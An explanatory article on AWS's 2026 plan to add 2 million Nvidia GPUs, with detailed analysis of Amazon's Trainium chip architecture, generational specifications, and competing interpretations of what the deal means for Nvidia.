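# AWS's plan for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's own Trainium chips

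## What AWS and Nvidia agreed in August 2026

On 26 August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Nvidia, the largest maker of artificial intelligence chips, announced a plan to install 2 million more Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) in AWS data centers during 2027 and 2028. The GPUs will come from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra product families, according to StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028*. The companies also announced work on general-purpose processors, networking, secure systems for the US government, Nvidia's open AI models and warehouse robots.

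AWS is both a customer and a competitor of Nvidia. Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna Labs, develops the Trainium line of AI chips, which AWS rents out alongside Nvidia's. Amazon presented the GPU expansion as a complement to its own chips and said customers could use either kind or both together. In the same statement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributed the expansion to customers' demand for Nvidia's platform. The two explanations have different implications for Trainium, because customers who came for Nvidia's platform will not switch to it as easily as those who want a choice of chips.

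### What AWS rents out, and what the chips do

AWS owns data centers and rents out the computing power in them, either by the hour or through longer contracts for large blocks of machines. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to pay $38 billion over seven years, or about $5.4 billion a year, for access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Inks $38 Billion Deal With OpenAI for Nvidia Chips* (2025). AWS has to obtain, house and power the chips, and find new customers when a contract ends. Its plan to install 2 million GPUs is therefore largely a bet that other companies will want to rent them.

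They want GPUs because of the arithmetic that AI models require. A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying them by other numbers. One small step might multiply a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of parameters by a list of 10,000 inputs, which takes 100 million multiplications. None of these depends on the result of another, so a chip can do many at once. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has relatively few cores and is good at long chains of varied instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, where every pixel needs similar arithmetic, and the design turned out to suit AI. The term "AI accelerator" covers any chip built or adapted for AI computation, including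 Nvidia's GPUs and Trainium.

Accelerators do two kinds of work. The first, training, sets a model's parameters. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, then software measures the errors and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. This cycle repeats with new examples. Thousands of chips may share one training job, and they must exchange results in every cycle, so a slow connection or a failed chip can hold up all the others.

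Inference runs the finished model to produce output. The parameters no longer change, and one user's request does not depend on another's, so an operator can spread the work over many separate groups of machines. A model can read a whole prompt in parallel, which takes a great deal of arithmetic and strains the chip's arithmetic units. But it writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each piece, which strains the memory. A training run ends, while inference costs recur for as long as people use the model.

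A count of GPUs is a loose measure of computing power because performance varies by chip generation and by task. On 1 December 2026 AWS began renting out systems with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The largest are UltraServers, AWS's name for groups of linked servers whose accelerators work as one large system. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) puts their GPU compute at 2.3 times that of the previous generation, which used Blackwell Ultra chips. In a speech reproduced in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, put the same improvement at two and a half times for inference and nearly two times for training. These are sellers' figures, but they imply that 2 million Rubin chips would do roughly twice the work of 2 million Blackwell Ultra chips.

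### The March plan and the two ways of counting

The August figure was in addition to the more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs, including Blackwell and Rubin chips, that AWS (2026) announced at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. AWS said it would add those GPUs across its cloud regions "starting in 2026" but gave no end date. On 19 March, Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale (very large data centers) and high-performance computing, told Reuters that the sales would begin in 2026 and extend through 2027 (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia to sell 1 million chips to Amazon by end of 2027*).

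Buck also described a broader purchase than AWS had, including Nvidia's Spectrum networking chips and its Groq chips. Nvidia had released the Groq chips that week, after a $17 billion licensing deal with an AI chip startup. Buck said AWS would use them with six other Nvidia chips to make inference more efficient. He called inference "not a one chip pony", which fits the split between reading and writing, since a chip that is best at one need not be best at the other. In its own post, AWS mentioned a collaboration on Spectrum networking but not Groq. Because the seller is the only source for the Groq purchase, it is probable rather than confirmed, and its size is unknown.

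The agreement also brings Nvidia's ConnectX and Spectrum-X networking gear into AWS data centers. Nellis singled this out as significant because AWS has spent years developing its own equipment for connecting servers. Buck said AWS would keep using its own network and use the Nvidia equipment for important workloads and the biggest AI customers.

By August, Amazon said, demand had exceeded the expectations behind the March plan. Some headlines described the new plan as a doubling and others as a tripling. Both are correct, because the 2 million new GPUs are twice the 1 million in the March plan, and the combined total of 3 million is three times the March figure. Digital Citizen's *Amazon Expands AWS NVIDIA GPU Commitment to 3 Million Units* used the combined total, writing that the agreement "triples an earlier commitment".

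The same article put the total at "up to 3 million", but AWS had promised "more than" 1 million in March, so the two plans together come to more than 3 million. *1.58-million-staff Amazon will soon have more Nvidia GPUs than employees* (Amir, 2026) used that form in the headline. Neither multiple measures how fast AWS's stock of GPUs is growing, because that would require knowing how many it had before 2026. Garman called it the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs in December but did not give the number.

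### The rest of the package

Vera, Nvidia's new CPU, is the largest hardware item after the GPUs. It is meant to support AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps. An agent may write some code, run it, read the error message, search a set of files and try again. The model itself runs on GPUs, but most of the other steps run on CPUs, and if those are slow, the expensive GPUs sit idle. Amazon lists running code, using tools, analyzing data and sandboxing (isolating an agent's programs so they can't do damage) among Vera's uses. Some of the chips will be standalone, and others will be in the same systems as Rubin GPUs, according to Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order*.

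It is unclear how many Vera chips AWS will take, as the joint announcement has no number. In a television interview the same evening, Huang said AWS was going to buy "millions of CPUs" (transcript in CNBC, 2026). Nvidia's standard Rubin rack, the NVL72, pairs 72 GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs, so even if all 2 million GPUs went into such racks, they would come with only about 1 million CPUs. Either AWS plans to install standalone Vera servers on a very large scale, or Huang was speaking loosely. By December AWS customers could rent Vera as part of the Rubin systems, but Buck still described the wider "Vera CPU-based infrastructure" as something the companies were working on. Amazon also has its own CPU, Graviton, so here too AWS is adding an Nvidia product alongside one of its own.

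The government part of the agreement is smaller and more definite. AWS and Nvidia plan to build "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs for federal and national-security work at Impact Level 6 and above. Level 6 on the US Defense Department's scale for cloud services covers information classified up to Secret. The term "AI factory" is less precise. In December 2025, AWS introduced a product of that name that provided exclusive AI infrastructure inside a customer's own data centers, Reuters reported at the time. Amazon refers to AWS's secure infrastructure when describing the government systems, which doesn't establish whose buildings will hold them.

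In the August text, AWS and Nvidia promise to work together on connecting GPUs more efficiently for large training jobs. StorageReview identifies the technology as Nvidia's Spectrum line, which was also part of the March deal. The text gives no quantities for the networking. AWS has meanwhile kept its own network central to its GPU business. The Rubin UltraServers that went on sale in December use AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter, which runs on the seventh generation of its Nitro cards and carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the sixth generation.

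The agreement also covers Trainium. Annapurna Labs will work with NVHBM, Nvidia's custom memory technology, as well as NVLink Fusion, the Nvidia chip-to-chip connection that AWS had already adopted for future Trainium chips.

Much of the rest was not new, and Amazon listed it under a heading about what customers can use today. Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose parameters anyone may download and adapt, were already available through two AWS services. Bedrock runs the models for customers, while SageMaker lets customers deploy and adjust them themselves. GPU-based data processing was also already available. For jobs in Apache Spark, a common program for handling large datasets, Amazon claims up to 3.7 times the speed of CPU-based systems and 30 percent better price-performance. For building the indexes that let software search by meaning, it claims up to nine times the speed at a quarter of the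 cost. These are best-case figures from a company selling the service, but they explain why some GPUs at AWS will never be used to train or run a chatbot.

Unlike the other items, the robotics one covers products that Amazon itself will use. Amazon's robotics division is adopting Nvidia's Jetson computers, which sit inside machines, and its Omniverse and Isaac software for simulating and training robots. Engineers can train a warehouse robot and generate artificial training data in simulation before testing the robot on a real floor. Nobody has said how many GPUs the robotics work will need.

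### A plan, a commitment or an order

In the key points at the top of its statement, Amazon wrote that AWS "will deploy" the 2 million GPUs, but in the text below it wrote that the companies "plan to deploy" them. It also used "will build" for the government systems in the summary and "plan to build" further down. The difference matters because a buyer can delay, shrink or stretch out a plan, whereas a binding purchase contract usually makes such changes expensive.

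Press coverage tended to describe the plan as a firm purchase, often only in the headline. Fierce Network announced an "order" but then wrote that AWS "expects to deploy" the chips. TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs* described Amazon as "buying" the GPUs at the top of the page, but its summary said Amazon was planning to add them. The Russian trade site ServerNews wrote that Amazon "will buy" the chips in the headline of *Amazon купит ещё 2 млн чипов NVIDIA и укрепит сотрудничество* (2026), but that it "intends to add" them in the first line. The investing platform Webull carried a piece that treated "the order for 2 million GPUs" as settled fact.

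Huang spoke most directly about the purchase. When CNBC host Jim Cramer remarked that Amazon had bought 2 million more GPUs, Huang used the future tense, saying, "They're going to buy 2 million GPUs." He was speaking as the seller, on the day Nvidia reported quarterly results, about what a customer would do. Nvidia's forecast that day gives his statement some indirect support. The company, which seldom looks so far ahead in public, predicted revenue growth of about 70 percent for its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of calendar 2027. Huang told Cramer that about half of Nvidia's business comes from the giant cloud companies, so Nvidia would be unlikely to make such a forecast without firm expectations of what AWS and its peers will buy.

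AWS still described the deployment as a plan three months later. On 1 December Garman told the company's annual conference that "we plan to deploy 2 million more over the next two years", and Buck, writing for Nvidia the same day, also referred to "plans". The safest description is a public plan that both chief executives have endorsed. "Order" is fair shorthand if readers don't take it to mean a contract with known terms.

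### What the companies did not disclose

The price is the largest unknown. ServerNews, relaying a Bloomberg report, noted that Nvidia and Amazon had not disclosed the financial terms, and the same was true of the March deal. If AWS pays between $30,000 and $50,000 per GPU, an assumed range that neither company has confirmed, two million GPUs would cost between $60 billion and $100 billion. A volume discount would lower the total, and a large share of the newest and most expensive chips would raise it. CPUs, networking, buildings and electricity would add to it. Huang said in March that Nvidia saw a total sales opportunity of $1 trillion for its Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027. The AWS plan would equal 6 to 10 percent of that, although it runs a year longer.

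The companies gave no yearly schedule either, and the two plans overlap. If AWS installed each plan's GPUs in equal yearly amounts, it would add about 500,000 in 2026, 1.5 million in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. Actual deliveries will probably be less even, because they depend on how quickly Nvidia can produce Rubin and Rubin Ultra and how quickly AWS can find power and finish buildings. The companies named no sites beyond AWS's "global infrastructure". They also didn't say how the GPUs would be split among the three families. Blackwell Ultra and Rubin differ in computing power by a factor of about two, so the split could change the plan's total computing power more than a delay of some months would.

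The companies also did not say whether the 100,000 government GPUs count toward the 2 million. Amazon's wording suggests they do, since it describes the 2 million as going into AWS's global infrastructure "including AI factories", and the government is getting AI factories. But the government systems are listed separately in the key points, as if they were a separate commitment. The government GPUs are either 5 percent of the 2 million or an addition that brings the August plan to 2.1 million.

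## Amazon's Trainium chips from the second to the fourth generation

Amazon started designing data-center chips years before the current demand for AI. In 2015 it bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip startup, which now designs Graviton CPUs and Nitro cards as well as Trainium. Nitro cards handle networking and security, which frees a server's main processor for the customer's work. Every machine in EC2, AWS's main computing service, runs on Nitro, as Dotson explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026). That includes the machines with Nvidia GPUs, so the GPU expansion also brings work for Annapurna.

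The nearest precedent for Trainium is Graviton, Amazon's own CPU. AWS had built its business largely on Intel's CPUs when it introduced Graviton in 2018, using designs licensed from Arm. Graviton is now in its fifth generation, and AWS still rents out Intel and AMD servers too. If Trainium follows the same path, AWS will keep buying from Nvidia as long as customers ask for its chips. The parallel is imperfect because most CPU programs need little change to run on an Arm chip, while many AI programs depend on Nvidia's own software.

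Cloud companies usually design their own chips to avoid paying a supplier's profit. When AWS buys a GPU, it pays for the manufacturing and Nvidia's margin. When Amazon designs the chip itself, it pays the manufacturer more directly but has to cover the cost of the design, which is about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, so only a very large buyer saves money. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes the markups of competing chip sellers as huge and quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying "your margin is my opportunity." A company with its own chip can also leave out features its customers don't use, and it has an alternative when a supplier runs short or raises prices.

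In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna into a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive. DeSantis reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rather than to Garman, and Xie and colleagues write that Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account outside AWS. AWS still rents out Trainium, and Garman still presents new versions at its annual conference. But AWS and Annapurna are now responsible for separate results, which probably leaves AWS freer to buy from Nvidia and Annapurna freer to look for customers outside AWS.

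### Inside a Trainium chip

Annapurna designed Trainium around multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of a model. A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, each with a tensor engine that multiplies matrices and three smaller engines. One of the smaller engines combines many numbers, for example by adding up a row. Another applies a function to each number separately, and the third handles unusual operations.

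The tensor engine is a square of 128 by 128 processing elements, or 16,384 in all. Each element holds a number, multiplies it by the numbers that stream past and adds each product to a running total. Engineers call this a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses. With 8-bit numbers, each element performs four multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for low-level programmers, gives the clock rate as 2.4 billion cycles a second. One core can therefore perform about 315 trillion operations a second, and the chip's eight cores together can perform 2,517 trillion, which is the peak that AWS publishes.

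The engines can reach that peak only if data gets to them in time. Most of the data sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast chips stacked beside the accelerator. Trainium3 has 144 GiB of HBM (a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes). Each of the eight cores also has a 32 MiB scratchpad made of SRAM, which is faster memory built into the chip, and a 2 MiB accumulator for unfinished results. The HBM holds 576 times as much as all the scratchpads together, but is slower. A scratchpad can deliver data about 20 times as fast as the HBM, according to AWS's *NKI Programming Model*. Another 128 small engines are used only to move data between the HBM, the scratchpads and other chips, and can do so while the cores calculate.

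Most processors have a cache that automatically keeps some data nearby. Trainium instead relies on its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, to plan what goes into the scratchpad and when, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* describes. Planning in software saves hardware and makes timing predictable, but a poor plan leaves the tensor engine idle.

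### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose a model has to multiply a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of parameters by the inputs for 512 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The matrices are too big for the tensor engine, so the chip works on rectangular pieces called tiles. With 16-bit numbers, the job goes as follows:

1. The compiler, or a programmer working by hand, cuts the parameters into 64 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and the inputs into eight tiles of 128 by 512. These are the largest tiles that the engine accepts.
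2. The data-movement engines copy tiles from HBM into the scratchpad.
3. The tensor engine loads one parameter tile into its square of processing elements, one number in each. In AWS's *nki.isa.nc_matmul*, the reference page for this instruction, this is the "stationary" matrix, because it stays in place.
4. The matching input tile streams through the square. This one step performs 8.4 million multiplications.
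5. The results go into the accumulator. Each tile of the final answer is the sum of eight such steps, since 1,024 is eight times 128, and the accumulator adds them up as they arrive.
6. One of the smaller engines applies whatever function comes next and puts the result in the scratchpad. From there it goes back to HBM or straight into the next multiplication.

The whole job takes 64 passes through the tensor engine. At Trainium3's clock rate, one core could finish in about 14 millionths of a second if every tile arrived on time.

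Often the tiles don't arrive on time, and AWS's programming tutorial *Matrix multiplication* shows how much depends on the plan. Its first version of a large multiplication fetches both tiles from HBM again for every pass. It performs 102 operations for each byte it fetches, but the core in the tutorial, an older design, needs 222 to stay busy, so the tensor engine sits idle more than half the time. A later version does the same mathematics on the same chip but keeps larger blocks in the scratchpad and reuses them, which raises the figure to 683 operations per byte and removes the bottleneck.

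A GPU divides the same multiplication among threads, small streams of work that each handle one number or a few. The programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the GPU runs many thousands of threads at once. When one group of threads has to wait for memory, the hardware switches to another group that is ready. This suits many kinds of programs, including ones that don't use matrices, but the chip needs circuitry to keep track of all the threads.

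Nvidia's GPUs and Trainium have become more alike in design. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), a technical study of Trainium3 by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, traces how Nvidia has added matrix hardware to a design that began with "a sea of threads". Its Volta generation added units for multiplying small matrices, Hopper added a unit for moving tiles, and Blackwell added a memory for accumulating results. Trainium, which Annapurna designed around tiles from the start, has a counterpart to each.

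Chen and colleagues also measured one benefit of Annapurna's approach. In their tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth even when it moved data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. Annapurna's engineers taught them the architecture and helped validate the experiments, so the work was not entirely independent. The measurements are still better evidence than a specification sheet, which gives theoretical performance.

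### Specifications by generation

The first Trainium, released in 2022, had only 32 GiB of HBM, and SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium2 Specifications Overview* judged it weak for generative AI. Trainium2 tripled the memory, but at launch SemiAnalysis still called it unproven for training and expected most of the chips to run inference.

The table gives peak compute at three precisions, because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit or 4-bit one, but it needs more memory and circuitry. TFLOPS means trillions of operations a second.

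| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to customers | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |
| Peak compute, 16-bit (BF16) | 667 TFLOPS | 671 TFLOPS | about 6,000 TFLOPS |
| Peak compute, 8-bit (FP8) | 1,299 TFLOPS | 2,517 TFLOPS | about 12,600 TFLOPS |
| Peak compute, 4-bit (FP4) | no 4-bit mode | 2,517 TFLOPS | about 25,200 TFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | 96 GiB | 144 GiB | about 288 GiB |
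| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | about 24.5 TB/s |
| Largest system | 64 chips | 144 chips | more than 1,000 chips (reported) |

All of these figures come from Amazon. Those for the two existing chips are mainly from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. Amazon has published Trainium4's performance as multiples of Trainium3's, which the table converts into absolute numbers. The system size is the least certain entry because it comes from Le Fil IA's *AWS présente Trainium4* (2026), a machine-written summary of a post by Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect. The documents differ slightly even for Trainium3, as AWS's programming guide lists its memory bandwidth as 4.7 TB/s.

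Amazon advertised the Trainium3 UltraServer as having up to 4.4 times the compute of its predecessor. More than half of that gain came from using more chips. The new system has 144 chips instead of 64, or 2.25 times as many, and each is about 1.9 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which developers often use for training, a Trainium3 chip's peak speed is barely higher than a Trainium2 chip's. But it has 50% more memory, 1.7 times the memory bandwidth and links to other chips that are twice as fast, so it can spend less time waiting for data. In Amazon's own tests with an open model from OpenAI, each Trainium3 chip produced three times as much output as a Trainium2 chip. That is more than the increase in either compute or memory bandwidth, so the faster links or better software probably contributed.

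Amazon's energy claims are harder to interpret. In its Trainium3 announcement, Amazon claims four times the energy efficiency in one place and a 40 percent improvement in another. The larger figure is for whole UltraServers and the smaller one apparently for the chip, but that would still leave a wide gap unexplained.

Trainium3 went on sale in December 2025, but AWS vice president Dave Brown acknowledged that Amazon had only recently installed it in some data centers at the time (Knobloch, 2025, *Amazon with new AI accelerator and Nvidia technology in the future*). A launch at AWS's December conference marks the start of deliveries, and large volumes come later.

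### How Trainium4 changed in a year

In December 2025 Amazon projected that Trainium4 would have at least six times Trainium3's 4-bit compute, three times its 8-bit compute and four times its memory bandwidth. A year later, in a speech to the AWS conference that Haranas reproduced, Garman said the chip was exceeding those projections, with ten times Trainium3's 4-bit compute, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. AWS now also lists five times the 8-bit compute and nine times the 16-bit compute.

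The tenfold figure overstates the gain for many users, because it applies only to models that can tolerate 4-bit arithmetic. Trainium3 can store numbers in 4 bits but is no faster with them than with 8 bits, as the table shows, while Trainium4 will be twice as fast with 4 bits as with 8. For a model that needs 8 bits, peak compute will rise fivefold. The 16-bit gain may matter more for training, since Trainium3 barely improved on Trainium2 at that precision.

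Amazon is addressing the loss of accuracy at 4 bits with a new number format. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and ordinary formats scale a small group of numbers together, then round each one separately to the nearest value. Trainium4 uses trellis coding, in which the value of each code also depends on the codes before it. This lets the encoder choose from many more than 16 values while still storing four bits per number, and it searches for the sequence with the smallest total error. Diamant (2026) reports in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* that the format reaches 98 percent of the theoretical limit on precision. Current formats get only about three bits' worth of precision out of four, according to Le Fil IA. These figures measure rounding error, so customers will still have to test how well their own models work in the new format.

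Garman also said that Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. Together with the other figures, this implies that a Trainium4 chip will draw about two and a half times as much power as a Trainium3 chip if efficiency means peak 8-bit compute per watt, or five times as much if it means peak 4-bit compute per watt. AWS could therefore install fewer Trainium chips in 2028 than in 2026 and still be expanding the program.

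Garman expects Trainium4 UltraServers to "start landing in production" in the second half of 2027. Systems with Nvidia's newest GPUs, Rubin, went on sale in December 2026, so for at least the first half of 2027 AWS will offer them alongside a Trainium3 design that is already a year old. If Amazon keeps to its schedule, Trainium4 should arrive in time to compete with the GPUs that AWS deploys later in the rollout.

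### Trainium3SR and the problem of writing answers

On 1 December 2026, AWS also announced Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a new chip built around SRAM. During inference, Trainium3 processes the prompt and the SRAM chip generates the answer.

Reading a prompt mainly strains a chip's arithmetic units, while writing a response mainly strains its memory. At peak speed, Trainium3 can perform about 514 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from HBM. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and each token requires two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip therefore has to use each parameter it fetches for about 257 tokens.

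Reading a prompt easily meets that condition. With a 1,000-token prompt, the chip can use each parameter it fetches for 1,000 tokens, so the arithmetic takes about four times as long as the fetching, and a chip with more compute would finish sooner.

When the chip generates text for a single user, it uses each parameter it fetches for only one token. Its arithmetic units are then busy about 0.4 percent of the time, so extra compute would make almost no difference. Operators therefore usually generate answers for many users together, using each fetch for all of them. This makes better use of the chip but doesn't speed up any one person's answer. The chip must also read a separate record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text.

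Answering one user faster requires faster memory, and SRAM is faster than HBM because it is on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Amazon demonstrated the effect with Ergo, a model it released the same day. Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with Trainium3SR, according to Amazon figures reported by Dotson. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. If the chips must read all 55 billion again for every token, at one byte each, 2,200 tokens a second requires reading about 121 TB a second, as much as the HBM of 25 Trainium3 chips can deliver.

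The drawback of SRAM is that it needs several transistors for every bit, so a chip has room for far less of it than HBM can provide. Holding all of Ergo at one byte per parameter would take the scratchpads of about 4,100 Trainium3 chips. A chip designed around SRAM will hold more than a Trainium3 scratchpad does, but a large model will probably still have to be spread over many chips. That makes the system best suited to customers who will pay extra for speed, such as developers waiting for a coding agent to finish.

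Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and AWS has promised more capacity over the coming months. Trainium3SR may compete with Nvidia's Groq chips inside AWS's own data centers, since both rely on SRAM to generate answers faster. Buck said in March that AWS would buy the Groq chips.

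## Three views of what the order means for Nvidia

AWS is taking 2 million more GPUs just as it prepares its most powerful Trainium chip, and there are three main explanations. Nvidia's executives say that customers want Nvidia's platform, so its place at AWS is secure and growing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told shareholders that AI work is beginning to move to Trainium, which would leave Nvidia with the customers who insist on its chips. The third explanation is that demand exceeds the supply of both chips. If so, AWS is buying all it can get, and the order is weak evidence of which chip AWS or its customers prefer.

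Everyone who makes these arguments has something to sell, and some make more than one. Jassy has argued both that Trainium is taking over and that AWS can't get enough capacity of any kind. Huang credits Nvidia's technology for its growth but also says Nvidia can't make enough chips.

### Customers who want Nvidia's platform

In the August announcement, Huang said the expansion "reflects customers' demand for NVIDIA's platform on AWS." By "platform" he means a complete system of GPUs, CPUs, networking and software. He explained its advantage on Nvidia's earnings call that evening, after Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Nvidia was investing in AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that were designing their own chips. Huang replied that many competing accelerators are "inference-specific chips for one cloud or one service", according to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp.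 (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). He said Nvidia's systems run in every cloud and handle every stage of AI work, from preparing data to running agents.

That flexibility matters to a company that rents out chips. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, and its owner has to keep it busy for years. If an AI company doesn't renew its contract for GPUs, AWS can offer them to almost anyone who runs AI models, but it can offer returned Trainium chips only to customers whose software works on Trainium.

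Huang also said he had heard that such investments now pay for themselves in less than a year. But Jassy, whose company is spending the money, has said that servers and networking equipment break even in under three years, according to VectorShift's summary of Amazon's July earnings call.

Nvidia's results, released the same day, showed very strong demand. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July, 106 percent more than a year earlier. Nvidia's data center business brought in $89.0 billion of that. Fortune (2026) reported that $48.7 billion of that data center revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, giant cloud companies such as AWS, and $40.3 billion from everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, governments and businesses with their own data centers.

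Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the call that the five largest cloud companies would make capital investments of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. That increase of about 63 percent is slightly less than the 70 percent growth Nvidia forecasts for its own revenue over roughly the same period. The totals also cover buildings, power equipment and the companies' own chips, so they can rise without Nvidia's position improving. If Nvidia's other customers keep growing faster than these five, its share of the five companies' spending will stay about the same or slip. The figures are therefore better evidence that Nvidia's position is secure than that it is growing.

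Kress said AWS is deploying the 2 million GPUs over eight quarters, from late July 2026 to July 2028, which would average 250,000 a quarter. Amazon's dates for the order are 2027 and 2028. The dates probably differ because Nvidia counts GPUs when it ships them and Amazon counts them when they go into service, some months later.

The range of products in the deal supports Nvidia's view better than Nvidia's overall results do. Kress said Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center had risen from about $18 billion with Hopper chips to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. Part of the increase comes from selling CPUs, networking and Groq chips along with the GPUs. AWS is buying some of Nvidia's CPUs and networking even though it makes its own. Сизов (2026), in *Amazon потроїв замовлення чіпів Nvidia через «зростаючий попит»*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report,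 called the deal notable for this reason and because Amazon was also investing in potentially competing chips. Nvidia probably still earns less than $40 billion per gigawatt at AWS, since the Rubin UltraServers there use Amazon's own network.

Much of Nvidia's growth has little to do with AWS. Sales to the cloud giants rose 13 percent from the previous quarter, while sales to other data-center customers rose 25 percent. Huang said those other customers need someone to build them a whole system, so they don't buy custom chips. AWS designs its own chips and builds its own systems, so demand from those customers is weak evidence of what AWS will do.

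Nvidia has also helped to finance some of the demand. Kress said it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies. She expected AI companies that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to account for about a quarter of its business the following year. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which rents Nvidia GPUs from AWS. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but said that the companies' own customers were real and growing in number, and that Nvidia's systems could go to someone else if a borrower failed. Nvidia's money may still be funding some of the customer demand to which Huang attributes the AWS order.

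### A shift from Nvidia to Trainium

In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that almost all AI had so far run on Nvidia chips, "but a new shift has started." He promised to keep AWS the best place to run Nvidia's chips and said AWS "will always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA." That gives Nvidia a lasting place at AWS, but as one option rather than the standard chip.

Jassy expects Amazon's AI chips to succeed the way its Graviton CPU did. He wrote that 98 percent of AWS's 1,000 largest computing customers now use Graviton because they get more performance for their money. That figure counts customers, not how much of their computing runs on Graviton. A company that runs some of its programs on Graviton and the rest on Intel chips counts as a user, so even if Amazon's AI chips fully repeated Graviton's success, Nvidia could still have a large business at AWS.

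Amazon has a strong financial reason to want the shift. Jassy wrote that Trainium would eventually save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expected AWS's operating margin to be several percentage points higher than if it relied on other companies' chips for inference. Nvidia's accounts make savings on that scale plausible. In the July quarter, Nvidia spent $24.1 billion to produce what it sold for $96.2 billion, so customers paid about $4 for every $1 of production cost.

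Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to be 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028. If AWS pays $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the range assumed earlier, Nvidia's gross profit on 2 million GPUs would be about $44 billion to $73 billion. Amazon could not save all of that by using its own Trainium chips instead, because Trainium has its own design and software costs.

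Amazon can act on this incentive most easily in Bedrock, where customers pay for a model's answers to their prompts and Amazon can decide which chip produces them. Customers who rent a server from AWS choose the chip themselves. Jassy wrote that most of Bedrock's inference already runs on Trainium.

The number of tokens Bedrock processed rose nearly 17-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍), a Chinese financial news site's account of Amazon's October earnings call. Jassy said on the same call that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's main computing service (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If Jassy is right, Trainium could become AWS's main AI chip without most customers choosing it.

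The shift appears to be under way. Trainium had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments by April 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and it made up more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips Amazon had brought in over the previous twelve months. By October, customers' combined commitments to Trainium and Graviton had grown more than 20-fold in a year, 鲍 reported.

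Two research firms have also taken Amazon's chips seriously. In August, before the Nvidia deal, Futurum Group's *Amazon Q2 2026* called Amazon's custom silicon a "strategic control point". In December Xie and colleagues wrote that Amazon had "finally proven itself", citing tests by their firm, SemiAnalysis, in which Trainium3 gave more performance per dollar than a current Nvidia system. Neither firm is disinterested, since Futurum sells research and advice to technology companies and SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its data on AI chips.

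Amazon's chip business is still small beside Nvidia's. Its annual run rate, which also includes Graviton and Nitro, passed $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Futurum. Nvidia's data-center sales were running at about $356 billion a year. The comparison understates Amazon's size because Amazon rents out its chips over several years. Jassy estimated in April that selling that year's chips outright, as Nvidia does, would have raised the run rate from $20 billion to about $50 billion, which is still a fraction of Nvidia's sales.

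The August order is consistent with the letter Jassy wrote four months earlier, since he has never suggested that AWS would buy fewer GPUs. In autumn 2025 he talked about buying "a lot of Nvidia" while describing Trainium2 as a multibillion-dollar business, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. In a market growing this fast, Trainium's share can rise while AWS buys more GPUs every year.

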